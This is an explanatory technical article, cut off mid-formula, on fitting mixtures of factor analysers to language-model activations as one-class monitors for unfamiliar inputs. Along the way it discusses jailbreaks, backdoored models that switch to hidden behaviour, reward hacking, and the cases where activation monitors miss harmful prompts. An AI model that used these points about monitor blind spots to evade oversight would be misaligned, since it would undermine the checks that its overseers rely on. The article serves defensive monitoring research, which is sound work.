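# Mixtures of factor analysers as a detector of unfamiliar inputs in neural network activations

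## Reading a network's activations for unfamiliar inputs

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) is a statistical model from the 1990s that describes a cloud of points in many dimensions as a set of overlapping regions. Each region has its own centre and its own small number of directions in which the points vary. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted MFAs to the internal states of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, to find concepts and to steer the models' output. MFAs may also be useful for safety. An engineer could fit one to the states that a network produces on ordinary inputs, then use it to score how ordinary each new input is. A monitor could raise an alarm when the score is low.

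### What a monitor reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the network computes at a given layer for a given token.

Most of the activations discussed here come from the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The vector after layer 22 therefore contains the contributions of 22 layers, added together in the same list of numbers.

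In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that list has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A request of 1,000 tokens produces 32 × 1,000 × 4,096 numbers, about 131 million, even counting the residual stream only once per layer. These raw numbers are "opaque to a human reader" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

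So a monitor's designer has to choose which activations to keep. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) keep one vector per exchange, taken from the residual stream at a middle or late layer, at the last token of the model's response. Each exchange becomes a single point in a space that has 4,096 dimensions for the Llama model. A poor choice can lose important information. For instance, averaging over all the tokens of a long prompt may obscure the one harmful paragraph in it.

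A detector can also work on the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes from an activation, instead of on the raw activation. An SAE is a second network that expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For some of the models Chen and colleagues tested, the SAE turns an activation of about 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, of which roughly 100 are active on a given input.

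### Two kinds of detector, and the labels they need

The usual monitor on activations is a supervised probe, a small classifier that engineers train on activations labelled safe and unsafe. A linear probe, the simplest version, multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the system intervenes instead of continuing to answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this family designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings have informed probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

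The main attraction of probes is that they add little computation. The network has already computed its activations to answer, so only the probe itself is extra work, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation could double the computing bill. Probes can therefore serve as a first filter. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, before a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

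A probe trained on labelled examples learns whatever separates the harmful ones in its training set from the harmless ones, and later harmful requests may not differ from harmless ones in the same way. Even a change in prompt length can matter, since Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones.

A one-class detector avoids part of this problem because its designer fits it only to normal examples and doesn't have to foresee the attack. Chen and colleagues gathered about 206,000 safe examples for each model they studied and built scores that rise as an input becomes less typical of that collection. Someone still has to confirm that the examples are normal, which is a kind of labelling.

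A mixture of factor analysers fitted to ordinary activations is a one-class detector, so it needs no examples of the inputs it is meant to catch. Unlike a probe, whose training set specifies which difference matters, it responds to any difference from ordinary activations, dangerous or not.

### Density, covariance and distance

A one-class detector needs to score how much an input differs from the normal examples. The natural statistical measure is probability density, which is probability per unit of volume. A model fitted to a set of points assigns high density where the points are close together and low density where they are sparse. The likelihood of an input here means the density that the fitted model assigns to its activation.

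The most familiar density is the Gaussian, or bell curve. In one dimension, it has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). In several dimensions, the mean becomes a vector and the variance a covariance matrix. The diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how much each pair of coordinates rises and falls together.

Suppose each activation vector had only two coordinates, with mean (10, 20), variance 5 in each coordinate, and covariance 4 between them. The coordinates tend to rise together, so the activations form an elliptical cloud stretched along the rising diagonal. The variance is 5 + 4 = 9 along that diagonal and 5 − 4 = 1 perpendicular to it, giving standard deviations of 3 and 1.

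Now two new activations arrive: A at (13, 23) and B at (13, 17). With a ruler, both lie √18 ≈ 4.24 from the mean. But A has moved along the ellipse, where points spread widely, and B has moved across it. Dividing each displacement by the spread in its own direction gives 4.24 / 3 ≈ 1.41 for A and 4.24 / 1 = 4.24 for B. This is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from a mean measured in units of the spread in each direction. With x for the activation, μ for the mean and Σ for the covariance matrix, the general formula is

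D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

which gives D² = 2 for A and D² = 18 for B. In two dimensions the Gaussian density is

p(x) = exp(−D²/2) / (2π √det Σ).

The determinant of Σ is 5 × 5 − 4 × 4 = 9, so the density is about 0.0195 at A and about 0.0000065 at B, a ratio of nearly 3,000. By Mahalanobis distance, 37% of points drawn from this Gaussian lie further from the mean than A, and about one in 8,100 lies further than B. Neither coordinate of B is unusual by itself, since each is 3 away from its mean, or 1.3 standard deviations. A detector that checked the coordinates one at a time would miss B because only their combination is rare.

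With a single Gaussian, density and Mahalanobis distance rank inputs identically, because the density depends on the input only through that distance. The rankings can differ when there are several Gaussians of different shapes, because a tight Gaussian has a higher peak density than a broad one.

With 4,096 dimensions instead of two, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. Typical distances are also larger. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point drawn from a Gaussian equals the number of dimensions on average, so if the activations were Gaussian, an ordinary one would lie about 64 from the mean. A distance of 4.24, which is large in two dimensions, would be far smaller than normal in 4,096.

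### From a score to an alarm

Designers therefore rarely derive the threshold from theory. They run the detector on normal inputs that were not used to fit it, then set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags a chosen share of them, called the false-positive rate. For a rate of 5% on 10,000 normal inputs, they set the threshold to flag the 500 with the most anomalous scores. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of genuine anomalies flagged at the same threshold, written TPR@5%FPR.

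AUROC, the other standard measure, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector gives a random anomaly a higher anomaly score than a random normal example. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalies score 3 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still be useless as a monitor. If it scores every anomaly above 90% of normal inputs and below the other 10%, its AUROC is 0.90, but at a 5% false-positive rate it catches no anomalies, because the threshold is above every anomaly's score. For a detector meant to run on live traffic, the detection rate at a low false-positive rate matters more than AUROC.

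When harmful requests are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a 1% false-positive rate on the 999,900 harmless ones produces 9,999 false alarms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of monitor, in which Claude assessed its own conversations in words. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labelled potentially harmful. If a monitor that reads activations matched that rate, it would catch 78 of the 100 harmful requests but raise 10,077 alarms in total, so about one alarm in 129 would be real. At a 5% false-positive rate, there would be about 50,000 false alarms.

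Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic whose first stage is a linear probe. When the probe flags an exchange, the system sends it to a classifier that uses more compute instead of refusing it, so the first stage can tolerate more false alarms. An earlier version without probes sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. An anomaly detector with too many false alarms to block requests by itself might still be useful as a first stage of this kind.

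### What "unfamiliar" can mean

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data used to fit the model or the detector. An input can be unfamiliar to the detector but not to the model. For example, a language model's training data may include a great deal about medieval Icelandic law, while its detector was fitted to a month of customer-service chats that never mention it. The detector may well flag a harmless question about the subject as an anomaly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one-class methods in general may give high anomaly scores to harmless inputs of a kind that was scarce in the training sample. More varied normal data would help, but it would also widen the range of inputs that the detector treats as normal.

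Safety teams usually want to detect new kinds of attack, typically jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak may ask about a common subject in an unusual way. A one-class detector can catch such a prompt without having seen a similar one, provided that the unusual phrasing shows up in the activation. However, some harmful prompts may not look unusual at all. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful requests in computer security closely resemble ordinary defensive work, and the activation for a plainly worded request for an exploit could fall in the middle of the cloud of normal activations.

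A model can also behave abnormally on familiar inputs. The Alignment Research Center's research note *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* distinguishes detecting such behaviour from ordinary outlier detection, because a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input or normally on an outlier. The note's clearest example is a backdoor, where someone has trained a model to act normally on clean data and differently on inputs that carry a trigger. Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at a task instead of doing it, is a less artificial example and can occur on routine tasks. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and probes that detect it.

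Activations have an advantage over text here because they depend on what the network did with the input as well as on the input itself. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* found that linear probes on the residual stream could predict when models with a backdoor would switch to their hidden behaviour. This does not show that a density model would detect the same activations, because a probe measures position along one chosen direction. If ordinary activations also vary widely in that direction, the backdoored activation is like point A in the example above, well displaced but not improbable.

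No published study seems to have used a mixture of factor analysers as a monitor with a separate dimension for each region, so the evidence comes mostly from related methods. The question is whether describing normal activations as many local regions, each with a few directions, identifies dangerous inputs better than simpler scores do. Those who favour the local description hold that ordinary activations stay close to low-dimensional subspaces, so distance from the nearest one exposes inputs that a global score would miss. Critics of likelihood reply that a fitted model can assign high density to inputs quite unlike its training data, which makes the score misleading however well the model fits. The most sceptical view is that a single Gaussian, with one mean and one covariance matrix, is enough.

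## How the mixture works and how each component gets its dimension

A mixture of ordinary Gaussians would need a full covariance matrix of 8.4 million entries for every region. Factor analysis describes a covariance with fewer parameters. It assumes that a few hidden quantities, called factors, produce all the correlations between coordinates, and that each coordinate also has its own independent noise.

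### One factor analyser

In symbols, a factor analyser generates an activation as

x = μ + Wz + ε.

Here μ is the mean, and z is a list of q factors, each an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The loading matrix W has one column per factor, which gives the displacement that one unit of the factor produces. The number of columns, q, is the latent dimension. The noise ε has a separate variance for each coordinate, and these variances form the diagonal of a matrix Ψ whose other entries are zero. Nobody observes the factors, but averaging over all their possible values leaves a Gaussian for x with mean μ and covariance

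C = WWᵀ + Ψ.

The two-coordinate example from the previous section fits this form, with one factor, W = (2, 2)ᵀ, and noise variance 1 in each coordinate. Every entry of WWᵀ is 4, so adding Ψ gives variances of 5 and a covariance of 4, as before. The factor moves activations along the rising diagonal, and the noise gives the ellipse its thickness.

Given an activation, the best estimate of its factors is

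ẑ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹ WᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The residual is what remains after subtracting the part that the mean and the factors explain, r = x − μ − Wẑ. Activation A lies (3, 3) from the mean. Its factor estimate is 12/9 = 1.33, which explains (2.67, 2.67) of the displacement and leaves a residual of (0.33, 0.33). Activation B lies (3, −3) from the mean. Its factor estimate is 0, so the whole displacement is residual. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of a factor term and a residual term:

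D² = ẑᵀẑ + rᵀΨ⁻¹r.

For A this is 1.78 + 0.22 = 2, and for B it is 0 + 18 = 18, the same totals as before. Roughly, the factor term measures how far the activation has moved within the component's subspace, and the residual term measures, in units of the noise, how far it lies off that subspace. A monitor can use the total or only the residual term.

The individual columns of W have no fixed meaning. For any rotation Q, WQ(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ, so W and WQ give the same covariance and the same likelihood for every dataset. For example, with two factors, the columns (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equivalent to (√2, √2) and (−√2, √2). The data can determine the subspace that the columns span and the spread in each direction within it, but not which axes to call the factors. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace, rather than any single loading vector, as meaningful. The ambiguity does not affect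 a detector's score, but it limits what an engineer can learn from an alarm, because a statement like "factor 3 is unusually large" depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Even the subspace is ambiguous when there are too many factors for the number of coordinates. In the two-coordinate example, W = (2.2, 1.82)ᵀ with noise variances of 0.16 and 1.69 gives the same covariance as the original values. Grushanina and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2023), in *Dynamic Mixture of Finite Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, cite a 1956 condition that rules out this ambiguity and implies a limit of (d − 1)/2 factors for d coordinates. The limit excludes even one factor in two dimensions but allows up to 2,047 in 4,096 dimensions, far more than anyone is likely to use.

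Principal component analysis (PCA) also finds a low-dimensional subspace, but ordinary PCA does not define a probability density. Moving a point along the principal subspace does not change its residual, so a detector based only on the residual would miss an activation that lay extremely far along an ordinary direction. Tipping and Bishop, in *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analyzers*, recast PCA as a maximum-likelihood model, which allows several such models to form a proper mixture. Their probabilistic PCA is factor analysis with the same noise variance for every coordinate, so Ψ = σ²I.

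The restriction matters if some coordinates are much noisier than others. Suppose the noise variance is 100 in one coordinate and 1 in the other 4,095. Under factor analysis, a routine deviation of 10 in the noisy coordinate adds 100/100 = 1 to D². If probabilistic PCA has used all its factors on other directions, it applies an average variance of about 1.02, and the same deviation adds about 98. D² has a standard deviation of only about 90 for ordinary points in 4,096 dimensions, so routine noise in one coordinate could shift the score by more than a standard deviation. A drawback of factor analysis is that it depends on the coordinate system. Rotating all the activations would change its fit but leave the scores of probabilistic PCA unchanged.

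### Many regions at once

A mixture of factor analysers gives each of its K components its own mean and loading matrix, and adds up their densities:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψₖ).

N(x; μ, C) stands for the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance C. The weight πₖ is the share of activations that component k produces, and the weights sum to 1. The responsibility of component k for an activation is the probability that this component produced it, which Bayes' theorem gives as

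Rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / p(x).

Suppose the Gaussian of the running example becomes component 1, with weight 0.9. A smaller component 2, with weight 0.1, has its mean at (14, 16) and W = (2, −2)ᵀ, so its activations spread along the falling diagonal. B, at (13, 17), was a clear anomaly under component 1 alone, but it lies close to the centre of component 2, which has a responsibility of 99.9% for it. The density at B rises from 0.0000065 to 0.0048, about a quarter of the density at A. This removes a false alarm if component 2 describes a real but uncommon kind of normal input. However, if component 2 formed around a few attacks in the training sample, the detector will miss those attacks.

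Responsibilities cannot serve as the anomaly score because they always sum to 1, so they compare the components with each other and don't show when all of them fit badly. For example, a third activation at (24, 6) lies far out along the direction in which component 2 varies. Component 2 has a responsibility of almost 100% for it because component 1 fits it much worse, yet the activation's density is about 60,000 times lower than B's.

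Modellers differ on whether the components should share one noise matrix, Ψ. Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, use a single Ψ, which they interpret as sensor noise, and allow separate matrices in a footnote. Shafran and colleagues also use a single Ψ. The choice matters for a detector because Ψ sets the scale on which the residual term measures distance. With a shared Ψ, a given residual counts the same in tight and diffuse regions, so the detector may be too lenient in the tight ones and too strict in the diffuse ones. Separate matrices correct for this but add 4,096 parameters per component.

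### Scoring without large matrices

The logarithm of one component's density is

ln N(x; μ, C) = −½ (d ln 2π + ln det C + D²).

Computed directly, both the determinant and D² require operations on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Two identities avoid this. The Woodbury identity gives the inverse:

C⁻¹ = Ψ⁻¹ − Ψ⁻¹W (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹ WᵀΨ⁻¹.

The matrix determinant lemma gives the determinant:

ln det C = ln det(I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W) + Σᵢ ln ψᵢ,

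where the ψᵢ are the noise variances. Inverting Ψ is trivial because it is diagonal, and the only other matrix to invert has q rows and q columns. In the running example that matrix is the single number 1 + 8 = 9. The noise variances are 1 and contribute nothing, so the determinant is 9, as in the direct calculation.

With ten factors, computing one component's D² takes about 49,000 multiplications instead of the 16.8 million needed with a full inverse matrix. A mixture of 1,000 components therefore takes about 49 million multiplications per activation, under 1% of the roughly 8 billion that an 8-billion-parameter model needs to process one token. A mixture of 32,000 components, the largest that Shafran and colleagues fitted, takes about 1.6 billion, a fifth of what the model needs. That would be a lot of extra computation if the monitor scored every token, but negligible if it scored one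 activation per exchange.

The saving in parameters is similar. With 4,096 dimensions and ten factors, a component has 45,056 parameters, of which 4,096 are in its mean and 40,960 in its loadings. A full covariance matrix alone has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 distinct entries. A thousand components therefore need about 45 million parameters instead of 8.4 billion.

A full covariance matrix also needs more data than most components would have. A matrix estimated from fewer than 4,097 activations has no inverse, so it gives no finite distance for most new activations. If 100 million activations are divided among 32,000 components, each component gets about 3,100 on average, which is too few for a full matrix but enough to estimate a few directions.

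### Fitting by expectation-maximisation

If we knew which component and which factor values had produced each activation, we could find the means and loadings by ordinary linear regression. But calculating the responsibilities and factors with the formulas above requires the means and loadings. Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits the mixture by alternating between these two calculations, using the latest estimates from one in the other.

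In the expectation step, the algorithm holds the parameters fixed. For every activation and every component, it computes the responsibility, the expected factors ẑ, and the expected value of zzᵀ, which equals ẑẑᵀ + (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹. The added matrix accounts for the remaining uncertainty about the factors, which is a variance of 1/9 in the one-factor example.

In the maximisation step, the algorithm updates the parameters. Let z̃ be the factor vector with a 1 appended, so that the mean can count as one more column of the loading matrix. The new values are then

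[Wₖ μₖ] = (Σᵢ Rₖ(xᵢ) xᵢ E[z̃ᵢ]ᵀ) (Σᵢ Rₖ(xᵢ) E[z̃ᵢz̃ᵢᵀ])⁻¹,

where E denotes the expected values under component k. This is a regression of the activations on the factors in which each activation counts in proportion to its responsibility. The new noise variances are the average squared errors that the regression leaves in each coordinate, including the uncertainty about the factors, and each component's new weight is its average responsibility. An earlier method by Hinton, Dayan and Revow had used gradient descent inside each round to fit the separate analysers. Ghahramani and Hinton's exact updates removed that inner loop, and with it the need to choose a learning rate.

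EM never lowers the likelihood of the training data from one round to the next, but it may stop at a local maximum. Ghahramani and Beal, in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, note that the likelihood has no maximum unless the covariances are limited. A component can shrink around a few training points, and its density there can grow without limit. In a detector, such a component would waste capacity on a few memorised examples and inflate the training likelihood. A shared noise matrix makes this collapse much harder because the same noise must also fit the other components' data.

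### Fitting by gradient descent, and at scale

Plain EM goes through the whole dataset in each round. Shafran and colleagues instead minimised the negative log-likelihood by gradient descent on batches of activations. The two methods are closely related. Xu and Jordan (1994) showed that, for Gaussian mixtures, an EM step equals the gradient multiplied by a matrix, and they gave an explicit formula for that matrix.

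Starting values matter with either method. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of placing the initial means. Entirely random positions gave the worst result. Training took 38,880 steps, and the means ended up at similar distances from one another. Starting from randomly chosen activations was fastest, at 26,136 steps, but reached a poorer likelihood than K-means, a simple clustering method that assigns each point to its nearest centre. Training from the K-means starting values took 28,008 steps, plus the time for the clustering itself.

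EM software for these mixtures can be slow in high dimensions. *A Hybrid Mixture Approach for Clustering and Characterizing Cancer Data* (2025) attributes one existing package's slow convergence, which is worst when there are fewer data points than dimensions, to its nested EM iterations. To speed up fitting, it estimates the factor models without forming large matrices, using the same number of factors in every component. *A Hybrid Mixture of t-Factor Analyzers for Clustering High-dimensional Data* (2025) addresses the same problem for mixtures that use t distributions instead of Gaussians. The heavier tails of t distributions make the fit less sensitive to outliers.

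The largest fit comes from Salwig, Kahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Sublinear Variational Optimization of Gaussian Mixture Models*. Their algorithm saves time by comparing each data point with only some of the components. It keeps a list of three candidate components for each data point, and a list of 15 similar components for each component, including the component itself. In every round, it scores each data point against its candidates, the components similar to them and one component chosen at random, at most 46 in all. It then keeps the best three as the new candidates. Two components count as similar if they assign similar densities to the same data. Distance between means would be a poor measure of similarity, because long, thin components can have distant means and still cover the same point.

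On four image datasets with 800 to 2,000 components, this was 3.3 to 25.6 times faster than conventional EM, and the likelihood on test data differed by less than 0.32%. Salwig and colleagues then fitted 500,000 components, with 10.8 billion parameters, to about 100 million small images in less than nine hours on one 64-core processor with 4 terabytes of memory. Each image had 3,072 dimensions, close to the 4,096 of a Llama activation, so size alone no longer rules out a very large mixture of activations. However, every component had the same number of factors, five.

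### One latent dimension for all

Most large mixtures give every component the same latent dimension. Shafran and colleagues chose ten factors per component "for simplicity", as a compromise between capturing the main local variation and limiting the computational demands of training.

Giving every component the same number of factors will be wrong for some regions if their true dimensions differ. Suppose activations vary in 3 directions in one region and 40 in another, and both components get 10 factors. In the 3-dimensional region, the seven surplus factors fit accidental patterns in the training sample. In the 40-dimensional region, 30 directions have no factor, so variation along them is treated as noise. Ordinary movement in those directions then adds to the residual term and may cause false alarms. Because Ψ is diagonal, the fit can compensate only by increasing the noise variances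 of whole coordinates, which also makes the component more tolerant of real anomalies.

Ghahramani and Hinton suggest choosing the numbers of components and factors by cross-validation. The engineer fits the mixture with several values of each and keeps the pair that gives the mixture the highest likelihood on held-out data. All components have the same number of factors. Choosing a separate number for each component this way is impractical, because 1,000 components with ten possible values each would give 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to try.

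### Information criteria

An information criterion needs no held-out data. It takes the likelihood on the training data and subtracts a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is necessary because an extra factor never lowers the maximum likelihood, even when the data contain no further structure. With 10,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, pure noise of variance 1 will show a variance of about 2.7 in some direction by chance.

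The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises each parameter by half the logarithm of the sample size, in units of log-likelihood. Adding a factor to one component adds 4,096 parameters. For a sample of 206,000 activations, about the number of safe examples that Chen and colleagues collected per model, the factor has to raise the total log-likelihood by about 25,000. If the component holds 10,000 of those activations, that is 2.5 per activation, which requires their variance along the new direction to be about eight times the noise variance. Selecting factors by BIC would therefore leave out a real direction with only four times the noise variance.

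Researchers have used such criteria mainly to compare whole models. Grushanina and Frühwirth-Schnatter describe work by Papastamoulis in which a Bayesian method infers the number of components and an information criterion then selects the same number of factors for every component. They consider this a strong restriction for many kinds of data.

### Growing the mixture one factor at a time

Kaya and Salah (2015), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, grow the mixture in small steps instead of trying every combination. They judge each step by message length, an estimate of how much information is needed to transmit the parameters and then the data. Extra parameters add to the message, but a better fit reduces the information needed to transmit the data.

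The algorithm starts with one component and one factor, which points in the direction of greatest variance. It then repeats a round of four steps:

1. It finds the component whose points look least Gaussian and splits it in two. The test is a form of kurtosis: it compares the average of D⁴ with d(d + 2), the value for a true Gaussian in d dimensions.
2. As an alternative to the split, it finds the component whose model covariance differs most from the covariance of its data, and gives it another factor. The new column starts as the direction in which that component's residuals vary most.
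3. It refits both candidate mixtures with EM and keeps the one with the shorter message.
4. It stops growing when the message no longer gets appreciably shorter.

After that, the algorithm removes the weakest component, refits, and repeats until one component is left. It then selects the stored mixture with the shortest message. So a component gets another factor when its residuals still have a strong common direction and describing that direction shortens the message more than splitting a component would.

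EM also deletes a component at any point during fitting if the sum of its responsibilities falls below half its number of parameters, or roughly d(q + 2)/2 data points. This minimum is small in 16 dimensions, where a component with two factors needs 32 points, but in 4,096 dimensions a component with ten factors needs 24,576. A sample of 206,000 activations could support at most eight such components, or 33 with a single factor each.

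That threshold is probably far too strict for activations. It is based on the number of data points, although each point in 4,096 dimensions supplies 4,096 numbers. Salwig and colleagues' largest fit had only about 190 training images per component, where the rule would require more than 10,000. Yet the likelihood on held-out images kept improving as the number of components rose from 500 to 500,000. Held-out likelihood would be a better guide for an engineer who wants the mixture that best predicts new activations.

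Kaya and Salah tested their method on much smaller problems. Given 1,000 points drawn from four two-dimensional Gaussians, three of which overlapped, it found the right number of components in 92 of 100 trials, compared with 56 and 33 for two rival methods. They also tested it as a classifier on nine datasets, with 16 to 256 dimensions and 400 to 70,000 samples, by fitting one mixture to each class. It came first or tied for first on seven. On texture images, it reached 77.2% accuracy, against 44.7% for a single full-covariance Gaussian per class. On handwritten digits, the two were nearly equal, at 93.9% and 93.7%.

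Growing a mixture this way to thousands of components would also be slow, because each round adds only one component or one factor and requires two refits.

### Priors that remove surplus columns

Bayesian methods start each component with more columns of loadings than it should need. They use a prior (an initial probability distribution over the loadings) that pulls each column towards zero. Only columns with enough support in the data stay large, and the number of these columns is the component's latent dimension.

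In Ghahramani and Beal's version, the prior on each column's loadings has its own precision, or inverse variance. If a column explains little, its estimated precision grows and its loadings shrink towards zero. The algorithm maximises a lower bound on the evidence, the probability of the data averaged over all parameter values. Averaging penalises complexity because a model with more free parameters spreads its probability over more possible datasets.

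The same bound determines the number of components. A component with too little data to justify its parameters ends up with no responsibility for any point, and the algorithm deletes it. To add components, the algorithm picks an existing one at random, favouring those that fit badly, and splits it. It undoes the split if the bound does not recover.

Their tests used small synthetic datasets. One had 18 clusters of 50 points each, and the algorithm found all 18. Another had six clusters in a ten-dimensional space, with true dimensions of 7, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The algorithm recovered all six dimensions with 300 points per cluster and also with 64. With 32 points, it estimated the two largest dimensions as 6 and 3 instead of 7 and 4. With 16 or fewer, it merged several clusters.

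When data are scarce, the method finds too few directions and too few regions, so it would describe the rarest kinds of normal input most crudely. This matters for monitoring because a one-class detector is already most likely to raise false alarms on those inputs.

The method seems to have had more trouble in higher dimensions. In Kaya and Salah's comparison, it reached 84.5% on the handwritten digits, reduced to 100 dimensions, while their own algorithm reached 93.9%. It also did significantly worse on the three other datasets with more than 100 dimensions.

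Later methods place the prior on an unlimited number of columns. Grushanina and Frühwirth-Schnatter describe one by Murphy and colleagues (2020), which infers the number of components and each one's number of factors together. Its prior pulls later columns towards zero more strongly than earlier ones. The algorithm draws many random samples of the parameters. At some steps it discards columns whose loadings are nearly all close to zero, or adds a column if there are none to discard. The user has to choose what counts as "close to zero". Discarded columns are not exactly zero, so removing them can bias the covariance. Grushanina and Frühwirth-Schnatter cite evidence that the usual settings shrink columns too strongly in larger datasets.

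The proposed method sets a finite maximum for the number of factors. Its prior on the loadings combines two distributions, a narrow "spike" that holds them near zero and a wide "slab" that lets them grow. The algorithm assigns each column of the loading matrix to the distribution that explains it better, and a component's latent dimension is the number of its columns assigned to the slab. The number of columns stays fixed during fitting, so the algorithm does not have to discard any.

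All these methods re-estimate the entire mixture while they search for its dimensions, which would take a lot of compute with thousands of components. A faster procedure would be to fit a large mixture with a uniform dimension, assign each activation to the component most likely to have generated it, and then choose each component's number of factors separately by the likelihood of its own held-out activations. For 1,000 components and ten candidate dimensions, that takes 10,000 small fits, whereas trying every combination would take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ large ones. The assignments would still reflect the uniform dimension used to make them, so it would be sensible to run a few more rounds of EM on the whole mixture.

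## The case for measuring distance from local subspaces

Supporters of a local score claim that ordinary activations fall into regions, and that within each region they vary in only a few directions and hardly at all in the others. A small displacement in a direction where activations hardly vary would therefore be better evidence of an unfamiliar input than a large displacement in a direction where they vary widely. The low-variation directions also differ from region to region, so the detector needs a separate subspace for each.

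### A small step in a quiet direction

Consider one component in a space of 100 dimensions, with noise variance 0.01 in every direction and two factors of variance 9, at right angles to each other. The variance is 9.01 along each factor and 0.01 in the other 98 directions. Because the noise is equal in all directions, the squared Mahalanobis distance splits into a part within the subspace and a residual part:

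D² = (y₁² + y₂²)/9.01 + e²/0.01.

y₁ and y₂ are the displacements from the mean along the two factors, and e is the distance from the subspace. Moghaddam uses the same split to recognise faces in *Principal Manifolds and Probabilistic Subspaces for Visual Recognition*. He writes a Gaussian likelihood as the product of a density inside the subspace and one outside it, and sets the noise variance to the average variance outside the subspace.

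For ordinary activations, D² averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14. Moving an activation one unit along a factor adds 1/9.01, or 0.11, to D², while moving it one unit out of the subspace adds 1/0.01, or 100 on average, which is seven standard deviations. At a threshold of 124, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector would catch more than 99.9% of activations moved one unit out of the subspace.

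Ordinary squared distance from the mean would miss nearly all the points that step out of the subspace. It averages 19, with a standard deviation of 18, and almost all of that average comes from the two factors. The step out of the subspace raises the average only to 20.

The total D² can miss an extreme movement along a factor because of the noise in the 98 directions outside the subspace. An activation 12 units out along one factor is four standard deviations from the mean, but this adds only 16 to D², which usually leaves it below the threshold of 124. The part of D² within the subspace averages 2 and exceeds 16 for only about one ordinary activation in 3,000. A monitor with a separate threshold for each part could catch both kinds of anomaly.

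### Whether anomalies appear in the quiet directions

The example assumes that unfamiliar inputs move activations off the subspace. Most direct tests of this come from image classifiers. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) studied a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. They took 512-dimensional activations from near its output and wrote D² as a sum over principal directions, where each term is the squared displacement along a direction divided by the variance in that direction. They then used different parts of the sum to score photographs of house numbers, which the network had not seen in training.

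The nine directions of greatest variance accounted for about 70% of the variance and gave an AUROC of 0.881 for detecting unfamiliar objects. The other 503 directions gave 0.941, slightly better than the 0.939 of the full distance, even though they were of little use for classifying familiar objects. A classifier restricted to them was right 20.5% of the time, while one that used only the top nine was right 94.1% of the time, the same as with all 512. However, Kamoi and Kobayashi used the same covariance for every class, so their result supports using low-variance directions in general and not local ones in particular.

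Measuring only the movement inside the subspace can also miss an unfamiliar activation entirely. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) explain in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* that such an activation may lie far from the subspace and still project onto a point in the middle of the ordinary data. They therefore also tested the reconstruction error, which is the length of the residual.

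The results for reconstruction error were mixed. On the same pair of datasets, it reached an AUROC of 0.967 at the layer nearest the output, compared with 0.950 for the likelihood inside the subspace. At the next layer tested, its AUROC fell to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, while the likelihood reached 0.888.

One possible reason is that the layers differ in how many directions are left over for an anomaly to stand out in. At the layer nearest the output, 29 of 512 directions accounted for 99.5% of the variance. At the next layer it took 239 of 256, leaving only 17. If so, the argument for residuals depends on ordinary activations using few directions.

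The most serious counter-evidence comes from Guan, Liu and colleagues, in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They reduced activations of an image classifier from 2,048 dimensions to 256 and compared reconstruction errors on familiar and unfamiliar images. The two distributions largely overlapped. To find out why, they wrote the error as

e = ‖x − μ‖ sin θ,

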